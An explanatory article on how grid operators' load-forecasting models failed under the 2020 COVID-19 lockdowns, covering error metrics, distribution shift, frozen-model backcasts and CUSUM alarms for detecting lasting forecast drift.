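# How electricity forecasters handled the pandemic lockdowns, and what it shows about monitoring deployed AI

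## How do grid operators forecast demand, and what is a distribution shift?

Electricity load forecasting predicts how much power the consumers on a grid will draw at a given time. Load is the total demand at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW), and the system operator has to keep supply equal to it. System operators in the United States include PJM, which covers 13 Midwest and Mid-Atlantic states and the District of Columbia; ISO New England; NYISO in New York; CAISO in California; and MISO, whose territory runs from the Gulf Coast to Canada. RTE is the system operator in France, and Terna is the operator in Italy.

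Grid operators rely heavily on statistical and machine-learning models that learn from past demand. In March 2020, governments closed offices, schools and shops to slow the spread of COVID-19. Demand changed within days, and the models began to overestimate it. Operators publish both their forecasts and the actual demand, so there is an hourly record of how models in daily use performed under conditions missing from their training data.

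### From forecast to power plant

Generators have to produce electricity at almost the moment consumers use it, because grids can store very little. All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, at a speed that in North America corresponds to a frequency of 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. The frequency rises as soon as supply exceeds demand and drops as soon as supply falls short. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares the grid to a water tank in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). Pumps fill the tank, customers drain it, and the water level has to stay within very tight limits.

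Small mismatches between supply and demand are constant and harmless. Governors on the generators raise output slightly when the frequency drops, and an automatic signal adjusts the output of selected plants every few seconds. A larger drift is dangerous because failure to hold 60 hertz can bring down a whole grid, according to the *2024 Energy Primer*, a handbook from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power.

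The automatic signal can only adjust plants that are available to respond. Gas turbines start quickly, but large steam plants start slowly, and many units must then stay on for a minimum period. Someone therefore has to choose in advance which plants will run, a step called unit commitment. That choice depends on the day-ahead forecast, which predicts the next day's load for each hour.

PJM's timetable shows the sequence. Anastasio (2020), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting*, a presentation by a PJM meteorologist two months before the lockdowns, gave these times:

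- At 10:15 a.m. PJM posts its forecast for the next day.
- At 11:00 a.m. the day-ahead market closes. Generators have offered power for each hour and buyers have bid for it.
- At 2:15 p.m., after a period for revised offers, PJM runs a reliability check with an updated forecast to see whether it has enough plants committed.
- At 6:00 p.m. it repeats the check if the inputs have changed.

In the second step, the market clears on the demand that buyers bid, and PJM (2023) states that its own forecast plays no part in this. PJM uses its forecast afterwards to decide whether the market's result will cover the load it expects. A sudden change in demand can therefore cause errors first in the private forecasts of the utilities that buy power and then in PJM's.

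From then on, newer forecasts replace the old one. PJM reruns its hourly forecast every hour, looking seven days ahead. A separate forecast covers the next six hours and is updated every five minutes. It draws a smooth curve from the latest measured loads to the hourly forecast. The software that sets each plant's output uses this forecast, and operators may send out new instructions as often as every five minutes. These updates can correct most of the error in a day-ahead forecast. But a slow-starting plant that wasn't scheduled the day before can't be ready by noon, and a plant that was scheduled unnecessarily may already be burning fuel.

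### Inputs and models

Forecasters usually predict load from the calendar, the weather and recent load. Offices and factories follow the calendar, so load differs between weekdays and weekends, and even Mondays and Fridays can differ from the days between them. Weather matters most. In weekday data from July 2021 to July 2022, one more degree Fahrenheit on the hottest days went with roughly 2,600 MW more load across the PJM grid. At other temperatures, a one-degree difference went with a load difference of as little as 400 MW.

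How a model puts these together is easiest to follow in a French example. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, used a generalised additive model, the type that the utility EDF relies on as its main forecasting tool. It adds up separate effects, each of which can be a curve. Simplified, it reads:

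load = effect of the day type + β × load one day earlier + γ × load one week earlier + curve for the time of year + curves for temperature + long-term trend + noise

The researchers fitted a separate version of the formula for each of the 48 half-hours of the day, using data from the start of 2012 to August 2019. Every number in the formula, including the weights β and γ, comes from those years. The formula predicts well as long as a Monday in March behaves like earlier Mondays in March with similar weather, which it normally does. Mike Knowland, who managed forecasting at ISO New England, said in the operator's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* that "people have routines and are creatures of habit." He was explaining why his team could no longer count on those routines.

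Operators seldom rely on a single model. New England's forecasters used nearly a dozen in 2020, each tuned to different sensitivities, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE produces weekly analysis of estimated impact of COVID-19 on consumer demand*. PJM had eight: four neural networks, which learn a flexible relation between inputs and load from examples; two matching algorithms, which find past days similar to the one being forecast; and two blends of other forecasts. In 2017, PJM also used a time-series regression, a formula fitted to the sequence of past loads.

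*Load Forecasting Overview* (Anastasio, 2018) lists two of the neural networks for abrupt changes in weather, a third for days when humidity or wind will matter, and a matching tool for holidays, and reports that the blends perform best on average. The operators on shift then compare the candidate forecasts and use their judgment to raise or lower the result. The same meteorologist said in PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* that Thanksgiving "is like no other day of the year."

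ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a version of its procedure from after the lockdowns, calls for one forecast by 5:30 a.m. and another by 9:30. The matching program picks up to five similar days, and the forecaster adjusts their loads for differences in weather and for growth or decline in demand. "Fast" neural networks give more weight to the past two days, while "regular" ones weight the recent past evenly. The forecaster combines the outputs, weighting each model by its accuracy over the past week, and can change the result by hand. If actual load then differs from the forecast by more than 400 MW and the gap seems likely to last, the forecaster issues a new forecast.

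Running many models protects an operator against the weaknesses of any one of them, such as a network that responds badly to a cold front. It protects much less against an event missing from all of their training data. Eight models trained on years when offices were open will tend to err in the same direction when the offices close. Models that adapt quickly should recover sooner, but Obst and colleagues describe a trade-off in every adaptive method between reacting to a change and performing well when nothing has changed.

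### Measuring a miss

Forecasters summarise errors in several ways, three of which recur in accounts of 2020. In the definitions below, F is the forecast for an hour, A is the actual load and n is the number of hours. Error is F − A, so a positive number means the forecast was too high.

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (F − A)

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |F − A| / A

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (F − A)² )

Bias is the average signed error. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, is the average size of the errors, ignoring direction, with each expressed as a percentage of actual load. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared error. It is measured in megawatts and gives large errors more weight. The table applies these measures to invented figures for four hours of a Monday on a mid-sized grid.

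| Hour | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (MW) | Absolute error (% of actual) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 13,200 | 12,000 | +1,200 | 10 | 1,440,000 |
| Noon | 12,750 | 12,500 | +250 | 2 | 62,500 |
| 4 p.m. | 12,250 | 12,500 | −250 | 2 | 62,500 |
| 7 p.m. | 14,700 | 14,000 | +700 | 5 | 490,000 |

The errors sum to 1,900 MW, so the forecast was too high by an average of 475 MW, which is the bias. The percentages sum to 19, which gives a MAPE of 4.75%. The squared errors sum to 2,055,000 and average 513,750, and the square root of that average gives an RMSE of about 717 MW. The 8 a.m. miss accounts for half of the total absolute error in megawatts but 70% of the squared error.

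A forecast can score well on one measure and poorly on another. One that is 1,000 MW too high every morning and 1,000 MW too low every evening has zero bias but is still inaccurate. MAPE doesn't show whether the errors run in one direction. A MAPE of 5% could come from scattered misses or from a model that is too high every hour, and only the second problem can be fixed simply, by lowering every forecast.

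According to FERC, next-day forecasts are usually accurate to within about 1 to 3 percent. PJM's *Load Forecasting* gives a target of within 3 percent of actual use. Additive models of French demand usually have a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of around 1 percent, but it rose to about 5 percent in the first weeks of the lockdown.

MAPE and RMSE score a forecast that is 500 MW too high nearly or exactly the same as one that is 500 MW too low, but operators treat the two errors differently. When the forecast is too high, they pay for plants they don't need. In *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (Tomich, 2020), J.T. Smith of MISO explains that the plants' owners "need to be made whole" because they were following the operators' orders, and that everyone on the system shares the cost.

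Too much power on the wires can also damage equipment, so operators have to turn plants down. ISO New England's *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use* (2016) describes a cold front in July 2016 that left New England's peak load 2,371 MW below the forecast one day and 3,450 MW below it the next. Operators told power plants to cut output or shut down.

When a forecast is too low, operators have to find more power at short notice. They can usually get it from quick-starting turbines, which cost more to run. If they cannot find enough, customers lose power.

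This asymmetry affects which forecast is best. Suppose each megawatt of over-forecasting costs a, and each megawatt of under-forecasting costs b. The forecast with the lowest expected cost is the level that load will stay below with probability b / (a + b). If the costs are equal, this is the median, the level load is as likely to exceed as not. If under-forecasting costs four times as much as over-forecasting, it is the level that load has only a one-in-five chance of exceeding. Real costs are less regular, and operators also hold spare capacity in reserve against surprises, but the calculation explains why they prefer to err on the high side.

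The calculation needs the whole range of likely loads, so a single number per hour is not enough. New England's operator was still working on forecasting that range in March 2026. That month, *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (Roberts, 2026) presented a method that runs realistic weather scenarios through the load model to show how uncertain the forecast is.

### When the data change

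A forecasting model learns from pairs. Call the inputs x (the day, the temperature, last week's load) and the load that followed y. The training data have a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. P(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", describes how likely each load is for a given combination. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and loads in the training data and the joint distribution in the data the model receives in use. A change in either P(x) or P(y|x) can cause one.

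In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, in an unusually hot week, temperatures that were rare in the training data occur every afternoon, but people respond to heat as they always have. A model will do well if it has learned the response to such heat, but may not if it has seen little of it. If a model had learned only from days when an extra degree added 400 MW of demand, and extended that straight line into weather where a degree adds 2,600 MW, five degrees of extra heat would leave its forecast 11,000 MW too low, even though the relation between heat and demand had not changed. More data from hot days would fix this, even if the data is old.

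In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same inputs are followed by a different load. If offices stayed shut on the Monday in the table, the inputs would still look familiar to the model: a Monday, an ordinary March temperature and a normal load the week before. But the load at 8 a.m. would be lower than usual, because nobody would be switching on the office lights and lifts. Training on another ten years of ordinary Mondays would only reinforce the wrong forecast.

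The boundary between the two depends on what the inputs include. Offices also shut on public holidays, but forecasters can handle those because their models have a holiday flag and the archive holds earlier holidays. With the flag in x, a closed Monday is just a rare input. The models had no flag for the first lockdown days, and the archive held no earlier lockdowns to train one on. The inputs soon became unusual too. By Tuesday, the "load one day earlier" in a model like the French one was unusually low, so some of the change reached the forecast through that input.

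Forecasters can also detect one kind of shift earlier than the other. They can see a hot week in the weather data before it begins. But the data doesn't record office closures, so they can detect that change only when the actual load comes in below the forecast.

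## What did the lockdowns change, and how wrong did the forecasts become?

### How far load fell

India had one of the steepest falls in electricity demand. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) puts demand during the country's first lockdown at 25 to 30% below the same period of 2019. Demand fell mainly because factories, businesses and electric railways had stopped. The paper is written largely from the operators' side; Michael Bryson, for example, was PJM's senior vice president for operations. France, Germany, Italy and Spain, the largest electricity consumers in continental Europe, all used less between March and June than a year earlier, with monthly falls of up to 20% in the worst-hit country. Across European countries, demand fell by an average of 10 to 15% during the first lockdown, according to Colelli (2021).

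These percentages depend on what counts as normal demand. Terna, the Italian grid operator, put demand in April 2020 at 17.2% below April 2019, or 18.2% after correcting for the calendar and temperature (FIRSTonline, *Coronavirus ad aprile crollano i consumi elettrici*, 2020). For northern Italy, *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (Scarabaggio, Carli and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network trained on 2015–2019 data to estimate what load would have been without the pandemic. Simple comparisons with earlier years had suggested drops of more than 40% on the worst days, but the largest drop was 35% when the model accounted for weather. The first restrictions, on February 23, closed schools all day and bars and restaurants after 6 p.m., and had no visible effect on load. The much stricter restrictions of March 9 visibly reduced it, especially on working days.

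Demand fell less in the United States. PJM's peaks on March 17–19 were about 5% lower than its models would have predicted, and the morning peak came at 9 or 10 a.m. instead of around 8. In July, PJM (2020) estimated that energy use had been down 8% on average since March 23, and told its members to treat the estimates as "a guide not a rule."

Weather can hide a lockdown's effect on electricity demand, as it did in Texas. The machine-learning company Invenia compared spring 2020 with spring 2019 in *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020). It found that Texas load was higher than a year earlier for several weeks in April, probably because of air conditioning in a hot spring. But when ERCOT, the Texas operator, ran the actual weather through its model of normal demand, it found that weekly energy use in late April was 4 to 5% below the model's estimate. In California,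 load fell between 10 a.m. and 7 p.m., but Invenia attributed much of this to new rooftop solar panels, which reduce what a household draws from the grid, so the lockdown's share is hard to separate.

Load also fell modestly in Australia. It was down about 5% on average in New South Wales and Queensland. In Western Australia, the workday morning peak dropped by roughly 6.5% in the first couple of weeks, while load at other hours rose slightly.

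Higher household use offset part of the fall in business demand. People working from home ran computers, lights and heating there, and PJM expected this to make up for part of the drop at offices and schools. "This is similar to patterns we typically see on a snow day," Bryson said in T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*. How much homes could offset depended on what had closed. In the Australian state of Victoria, the lockdown mainly affected commercial businesses while large industry kept running, and extra household use made up for the loss. Italy shut all non-essential production, and in April demand fell 34% among large industrial users and 60% on the railways, far more than households could replace.

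The offset also changed how demand varied over the day, because homes and offices use power at different hours. In New York, demand fell most between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) plots Boston's load on March 20 in 2019 and in 2020, both weekdays with similar weather. The 2019 curve has two pronounced peaks, while the 2020 curve is nearly flat, with a small rise in the early evening.

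### How wrong the day-ahead forecasts became

The most careful early measurement for a single operator is in *The Economic Costs of Forecasting Errors in the PJM Interconnection* (Brewer, 2020), an article for the International Association for Energy Economics. Brewer first measured how much load had changed. He paired each hour of 2020 with the hour from earlier years that had the most similar weather, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. He then compared the difference in load between paired hours from March 1 to April 7 with the difference in January and February, and found that load had fallen by 10.6%.

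He measured the error of the forecast that PJM published at 9:45 a.m. the day before, shortly before buyers had to submit their bids. Its average absolute error in the pandemic weeks was about 3% of load. By percentage error, March 2020 was the fourth-worst month in a little over six years of data, and after its first week April was on course to be the worst. But because demand is low in March, the month ranked only 23rd of 76 by total absolute error in megawatts.

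The March average includes about two weeks from before most closures, so it understates the error after they began. The April ranking rests on only seven days. In *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021) later computed the day-ahead MAPE for whole months in all seven US wholesale markets. In PJM, the April error was about as large as the March error.

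| Market | March 2019 | March 2020 | April 2019 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| MISO | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| ISO New England | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| NYISO (New York) | 2.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| CAISO (California) | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| SPP (central states) | 4.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
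| Average | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

PJM itself reported an average hourly error of 2.64% for June 2020 (Monzon, 2020, *System Operations Report*), close to the 2.7% given by Ruan and colleagues. For March 2021, it reported 1.54% (Monzon, 2021, *System Operations Report*).

MISO's error more than doubled in April, but the average across the seven markets rose by only half a percentage point, and Ruan and colleagues judged the overall effect "rather limited." That is a fair description of the forecasts operators published, but those forecasts are weaker evidence of how the models performed, because they include any changes forecasters made by hand. PJM's staff had begun lowering their forecasts by March 16. The French additive model's error of about 5%, by contrast, is for forecasts that no expert had corrected.

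In the table, New York's forecasts were better than a year earlier, but *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that the pandemic had made them worse, with significantly larger errors in the four weeks after the stay-at-home order than in January 2020. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement, since New York's forecasts in spring 2019 were unusually poor compared with those of its neighbours.

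California's results are also hard to interpret. Chen, Yang and Zhang compared randomly selected April days and found that the state's over-forecasting grew from 1.28% in 2019 to 5.39% in 2020. In the same comparison for Germany, the error changed direction and got smaller, going from an under-forecast of 3.51% to an over-forecast of 2.49%.

In Great Britain, the day-ahead forecast became more accurate in the first lockdown week, even though demand fell sharply. *Impact of the COVID-19 Lockdown on the Electricity System of Great Britain* (2021) compared that week with one three weeks earlier. Average demand was 24% lower and the peak 20% lower, and warmer weather could account for only about two percentage points of that. The paper suggests that a flatter day is easier to predict, but warns that other factors also affect the error. The comparison also covers only a few weekdays, so the evidence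 is weak.

Terna, the Italian grid operator, also reported little loss of accuracy. Chen, Bryson and colleagues put its average MAPE for March and April at 1.99% in 2020, against 1.74% in 2019, even though Graf, Quaglia and Wolak (2022), in *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance*, estimated that Italian demand fell by 20%. But in an outside check of Terna's day-ahead forecasts for northern Italy, Scarabaggio and colleagues found that the average absolute error during the pandemic was more than four times its normal size.

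The two results measure different things. The north is the industrial part of the country and was locked down first. The outside study ran to the end of May and took its "normal" error from a random sample of 2015–2019 rather than from the previous spring. These differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in one result and a rise of a seventh in the other. The 1.99% is best read as the operator's national average for its own corrected forecast, and it does not rule out much larger errors in the north.

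López, Valero and Senabre (2025) found in *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting* that the accuracy of their forecasts for Spain "significantly diminished" as soon as the restrictions began. The forecasts came from Miguel Hernández University in Elche, according to the description of Lopez Garcia's dataset *Load forecasting - COVID period* (2025), and the national operator supplied the actual load. The finding therefore concerns a set of autoregressive and neural-network models and isn't directly comparable with Terna's figure. In ordinary times, a good Spanish model has an average error of about 1.5%, according to Caro and Juan (2022) in *Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, a project funded by the Spanish operator.

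### The hours that went wrong

Monthly averages don't show what time of day the errors occurred. Invenia plotted weekday errors by hour for the last weeks of March and April and compared them with the 2017–2019 average. In MISO, PJM and New York, the error spiked at 6 a.m. because the forecasts predicted that load would climb towards the morning peak at the usual time, but people were getting up later.

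Invenia's post is a company blog, but other evidence points to the same part of the day. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* describes ERCOT's comparison of actual load with its model of normal load in April. Load was 6 to 10% below normal between 6 and 10 a.m., with the largest gaps at 7 and 8 a.m. These gaps measure how much behaviour had changed, not the error in the published day-ahead forecast. In Britain, the morning peak came an hour later, at 9 instead of 8.

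A delay does its damage on the slope and much less at the peak. Let L(t) be the load that a model expects at time t, and suppose that everyone starts the day δ hours late but otherwise behaves as usual. Actual load is then L(t − δ), and the error is

F − A = L(t) − L(t − δ) ≈ δ × (hourly rise in load at time t)

In an invented example, load on a large grid normally rises from 80,000 MW at 5 a.m. to 86,000 at 6, 92,000 at 7 and 95,000 at 8, then dips to 94,000 at 9. If the whole morning pattern starts an hour later, the forecast for 6 a.m. is 6,000 MW too high, or 7.5% of actual load. At 8 a.m. it is only 3,000 MW too high, and at 9 it is 1,000 MW too low. These errors occur even though people use as much electricity as before, only an hour later. A general fall in demand then adds over-forecasting at every hour, which is what Invenia saw in the central states from April 20.

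Brewer found a much smaller change in the shape of PJM's daily curve. Averaged over March and early April, the curve was lower, but its shape was much the same apart from a slightly longer and flatter mid-morning peak. PJM's report that the peak came one to two hours late covers only three days in mid-March. Brewer's average combines such days with two ordinary weeks, which would blur such a shift, but the first days may also have been the most unusual.

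### Why a lockdown week misled the models

Later mornings explain errors within a day, but changes in the weekly pattern also caused errors. Models that use yesterday's load have to learn that load rises sharply from Sunday to Monday and falls sharply from Friday to Saturday. During the lockdown, these changes became smaller. Daily load curves in France and Italy moved towards the shape of a Saturday, weekday loads in many US regions resembled weekend loads, and Brazil's planners treated the Sunday profile as the typical day in some months.

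Obst and colleagues saw the lockdown's effect inside their French model when they let its coefficients adjust to the load of March 16 to April 15. For the half-hour from 8 p.m., only the coefficients on past load changed noticeably. Those on the previous day's load fell for working days, most for Monday, and rose for the weekend, most for Saturday. The coefficient on the load one week earlier also fell, because demand was still falling from week to week.

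A toy example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that load at 8 p.m. is normally 48,000 MW on Sunday and 60,000 MW on Monday, and that the model simply multiplies:

Monday's weight = 60,000 / 48,000 = 1.25

In lockdown, Sunday comes in at 46,000 MW and Monday at 50,000 MW.

Monday's forecast = 1.25 × 46,000 = 57,500 MW

The forecast is 7,500 MW too high, an error of 15%, even though the model used Sunday's actual lockdown load. The correct weight would have been 50,000 / 46,000, or about 1.09. For Saturday, the forecast is too low. If Friday is normally 60,000 MW and Saturday 51,000, the model has learned a weight of 0.85. A lockdown Friday of 50,000 MW then gives a Saturday forecast of 42,500, which is 5,500 MW too low if the actual load is 48,000. The correct weight is now 0.96. So Monday's weight has to fall and Saturday's has to rise, as in the French model.

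This is a concept shift, and it shows why fresh inputs were not enough.

The multiplication leaves out another weakness of real formulas. Part of the French forecast comes from terms for the day type, the season and the temperature, which stay at their old level however low yesterday's load was. Suppose Tuesday's forecast is 12,000 MW plus 0.8 times Monday's load. After a normal Monday of 60,000 MW, the forecast is 60,000 MW. After a lockdown Monday of 50,000 MW, it is 52,000 MW. If the load stays at 50,000 MW, the forecast will be 2,000 MW too high on both Tuesday and Wednesday. These terms help explain why the unadjusted French model kept over-predicting for weeks.

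Electricity demand under lockdown only roughly resembled a Saturday's. Chen, Yang and Zhang report that forecasters got limited benefit from relabelling every day as a Saturday. In France, such a forecast was too low.

On public holidays, forecasts were too low instead of too high. In Spain, May 1 normally cuts demand by 25% compared with the same weekday in the weeks before and after. Caro and Juan found that the cut was only 15% in 2020, because many of the workplaces that close for the holiday were already closed. If demand on an ordinary lockdown Friday were 50,000 MW, a model applying the usual 25% cut would forecast 37,500 MW for the holiday, but a 15% cut would put actual demand at 42,500 MW. Spanish forecasts for the Thursday and Friday before Easter were also well below actual demand, so operators who had spent weeks correcting for overestimates faced a shortfall on those days.

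## Which signals showed operators the size of the change?

Blagoy Borissov, MISO's forecasting manager, told Tomich in April 2020 that his team was trying to work out when load would change, "by how much and what is that attributable to?" Noticing a change, measuring it and attributing it to a cause are separate tasks. Noticing was the easiest of the three because governments announced the lockdowns, but the official dates were a poor guide to when load would change.

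### Noticing the change

Narajewski and Ziel (2020), in *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns*, studied hourly load in Italy, Germany, France, Spain and Poland up to April 15. Closing schools had no visible effect on Italian load, as Scarabaggio and colleagues also found for the north. Italian load clearly departed from normal only after the government closed non-essential shops and services, and it then took a couple of days to settle, perhaps because some businesses were slow to shut. In France, load fell before the restrictions took effect. Households and firms may have reacted early, though the researchers note that temperature and electricity exports could also have contributed. A forecaster who lowered the forecast on each official date would have lowered it too early in Italy, when schools closed, and too late in France.

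How large the change looked also depended on which figure the operator watched. On April 7, ERCOT reported little effect on daily peaks in Texas and a fall of about 2% in weekly energy use (Postelwait, 2020, *ERCOT Sees Limited COVID-19 Impact on Texas Grids*). The early-morning shortfall described in the previous section had already appeared by then, but anyone tracking only the peaks could have concluded that little had changed.

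### The frozen-model backcast

To measure the change, operators needed an estimate of what load would have been without the pandemic. The previous year's load is the simplest choice, but the weather was different then. Load also normally falls in spring, so a comparison with the weeks just before the lockdown exaggerates the lockdown's effect, as Narajewski and Ziel found for Italy.

ISO New England used one of its own forecasting models instead:

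1. As the restrictions began, forecasters stopped giving new data to one of their models. The others went on learning from recent load.
2. Once the actual weather was known, they ran the frozen model with it in place of the weather forecast. The result is a backcast: the load to expect in that weather if people had behaved as before.
3. Each week they compared the backcast with actual load.
4. They also ran the model with ten-year average weather, to show how far unusual weather had moved the estimate.

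In the spring, actual load was 3 to 5% below the backcast.

Even with its coefficients held constant, a model that uses recent load as an input will understate the lockdown's effect. In the previous section's Tuesday example, the low Monday load lowered the forecast from 60,000 MW to 52,000 MW. Comparing the actual load of 50,000 MW with the lower forecast suggests that the lockdown removed only 2,000 MW, when it removed 10,000 MW. A backcast therefore has to leave out recent load or replace it with the model's own estimates.

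An operator can also build a frozen model after the event if it has kept its old data. The weekly charts from NYISO (2020) had no backcast on July 13. By July 28, NYISO had added one, using models whose training data ended in February.

An invented example shows how a backcast splits a forecast error:

Day-ahead forecast = 20,000 MW
Backcast = 19,500 MW
Actual load = 18,000 MW

Total miss = 20,000 − 18,000 = 2,000 MW
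Weather = 20,000 − 19,500 = 500 MW
Behaviour = 19,500 − 18,000 = 1,500 MW, or 7.7% of the backcast

The forecast and the backcast differ only in their weather inputs, so the 500 MW gap between them comes from error in the weather forecast. The other 1,500 MW of error remains even with the correct weather. This split is valid only if both figures come from the same frozen model. If a forecaster had already cut the published forecast to 19,000 MW by hand, the "weather" part would come out at −500 MW, which would combine weather error with the manual correction.

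The percentage also depends on the denominator. Dividing the same 1,500 MW by actual load gives 8.3%. Seymour (2020), in *MISO Update for Michigan Public Service Commission*, put MISO's energy use and load in May about 10.6% below normal. But the average loads in the same presentation, 70,300 MW simulated and 63,600 MW actual, give a fall of 9.5%. The 10.6% figure matches the energy totals if the difference is divided by actual instead of simulated energy.

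### New York's three measures

NYISO eventually published three weekly comparisons side by side. Two of them start from "expected load", a forecast for the whole of 2020 that the operator had made before the pandemic and spread over the days of the year. NYISO defines the measures as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Actual difference | Actual load − expected load | Weather, the economy, the virus and anything else |
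| Weather-normalised difference | Load estimated for normal weather − expected load | Everything except weather |
| Backcast difference | Actual load − backcast | Everything except weather |

The second and third measures both remove the effect of weather. For the weather-normalised difference, NYISO estimates what load on a given date would have been in normal weather and compares that with a forecast that also assumes normal weather. The backcast difference compares actual load with a backcast that uses the actual weather.

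Adjusting for weather made a large difference to the estimate of the pandemic's effect. In July, Alonge (2020), a forecaster at NYISO, estimated that weather had reduced New York's energy use by 900 gigawatt-hours in 2020 and that COVID-19 had reduced it by 3,000. Attributing the whole 3,900 gigawatt-hour shortfall to the pandemic would have overstated its effect by 30%.

The two weather-neutral measures can still differ because their models are trained on data from different periods. The weather-normalising models use the most recent 12 months, so they reflect new responses to weather, but their data includes the lockdown. The backcast models use data that ends in February, which excludes the lockdown along with any more recent change in how people respond to heat or cold.

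Both measures depend on the model behind them. NYISO updated its hourly simulation model on April 20 and said this changed the deficits it had reported for April by roughly 2 to 3%. Statewide weekday deficits that month ranged from about 4% at midnight to 15% at 7 a.m., so the choice of model noticeably affected the result.

### How large an error is abnormal?

Backcasts differ from actual load by some amount every day, so operators needed a way to distinguish the effect of a lockdown from ordinary model error. CAISO's *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020) treats the whole gap as model error, of which COVID-19 is one component. CAISO attributed its latest errors to the stay-at-home order because they fell outside the normal range.

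The range of normal error also shows how precise the measurement is. Suppose the model in the example above normally errs by up to 2% of the backcast, or 390 MW. The 1,500 MW gap is well outside that range, so something has changed. But ordinary error could have made the gap up to 390 MW too large or too small, so the change in behaviour is between 1,110 and 1,890 MW.

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking and Analyzing the Short-Run Impact of COVID-19*, applied a similar method as outside researchers to all seven US wholesale markets. For each market, or part of one, they tried 500 neural networks that estimate load from weather and calendar data, kept the 100 most accurate, and averaged their backcasts. The table gives the percentage by which actual load fell below the backcast. The brackets give the 10th to 90th percentile range of the estimates, and a negative number means load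 was above the backcast.

| Market | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO | −1.5 (−3.9 to 0.8) | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5) | 10.1 (8.2 to 11.9) |
| ISO New England | 0.9 (−1.3 to 2.9) | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.3) | 6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) |
| NYISO | 0.1 (−1.7 to 1.9) | 3.6 (1.5 to 5.4) | 8.4 (6.5 to 10.3) |
| PJM | −1.0 (−3.0 to 0.9) | 0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) | 6.9 (4.7 to 8.9) |
| ERCOT | −4.1 (−7.1 to −1.4) | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.0) | 5.0 (2.5 to 7.3) |
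| MISO | −0.4 (−2.4 to 1.4) | 1.0 (−1.2 to 2.9) | 8.9 (7.0 to 10.9) |
| SPP | −1.1 (−3.1 to 0.7) | −0.1 (−2.4 to 2.1) | 5.1 (2.6 to 7.2) |

In March, the range included zero in four of the seven markets. By April, load was clearly down everywhere.

The rule can fail, as it did for Texas, whose February range excludes zero even though the state had no lockdown that month. The networks were trained on the same data, so the spread between their predictions doesn't reflect errors they share. A model's past errors in months outside its training data give a safer normal range.

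The outside estimates for April are close to several operators' own figures. MISO's simulated and actual loads imply a fall of 9.1%, compared with 8.9% in the table, and ERCOT's estimate for late April was 4 to 5%, compared with 5.0%. New England's own range of 3 to 5% is somewhat lower than the outside figure. So a few weeks into the lockdowns, two groups working separately could often measure the total change to within a percentage point or two.

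Earlier estimates were much less consistent. Brewer, who also matched hours by weather, put PJM's fall at 10.6% for March 1 to April 7, while the table shows 0.5% for March. The extra week in April cannot explain such a large difference.

California is the other exception. CAISO reported that weekday demand fell by an average of 2.4% from late March to late July, and by up to 5.0% at peak hours, far below the 10.1% reduction that Ruan and colleagues found for April. CAISO's average is lower partly because it includes July, when CAISO found little or no reduction. New rooftop solar panels may explain some of the rest, because the outside models used temperature, humidity and wind but not the number of panels. An error outside the normal range is therefore good evidence that something changed, but it gives little evidence of the cause.

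### An alarm on forecast errors

A lasting shift can consist of daily errors that each look unremarkable. Quality-control engineers have a standard tool for this problem, a running sum of signed errors known as a CUSUM. With e for the day's average error (forecast minus actual), the version that detects over-forecasting is:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + e − k)

An alarm sounds when S passes a threshold, h. The allowance k stops small errors from accumulating, and the floor at zero stops a run of low forecasts from hiding a later run of high ones. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets k at half the shift one wants to catch quickly. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that this value detects that shift fastest for a given rate of false alarms, but a small k reacts slowly to large shifts.

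Suppose a model's daily errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 400 MW, and the operator wants to catch a lasting shift of 400 MW. Then k is 200 MW. In this invented week, offices close on day 3:

| Day | Error (MW) | Error − k | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | −300 | −500 | 0 |
| 3 | +700 | +500 | 500 |
| 4 | +900 | +700 | 1,200 |
| 5 | +800 | +600 | 1,800 |
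| 6 | +1,000 | +800 | 2,600 |

With a threshold of 2,000 MW, the alarm goes off on day 6. A rule that flags only single errors above three standard deviations, or 1,200 MW, would not have gone off at all that week.

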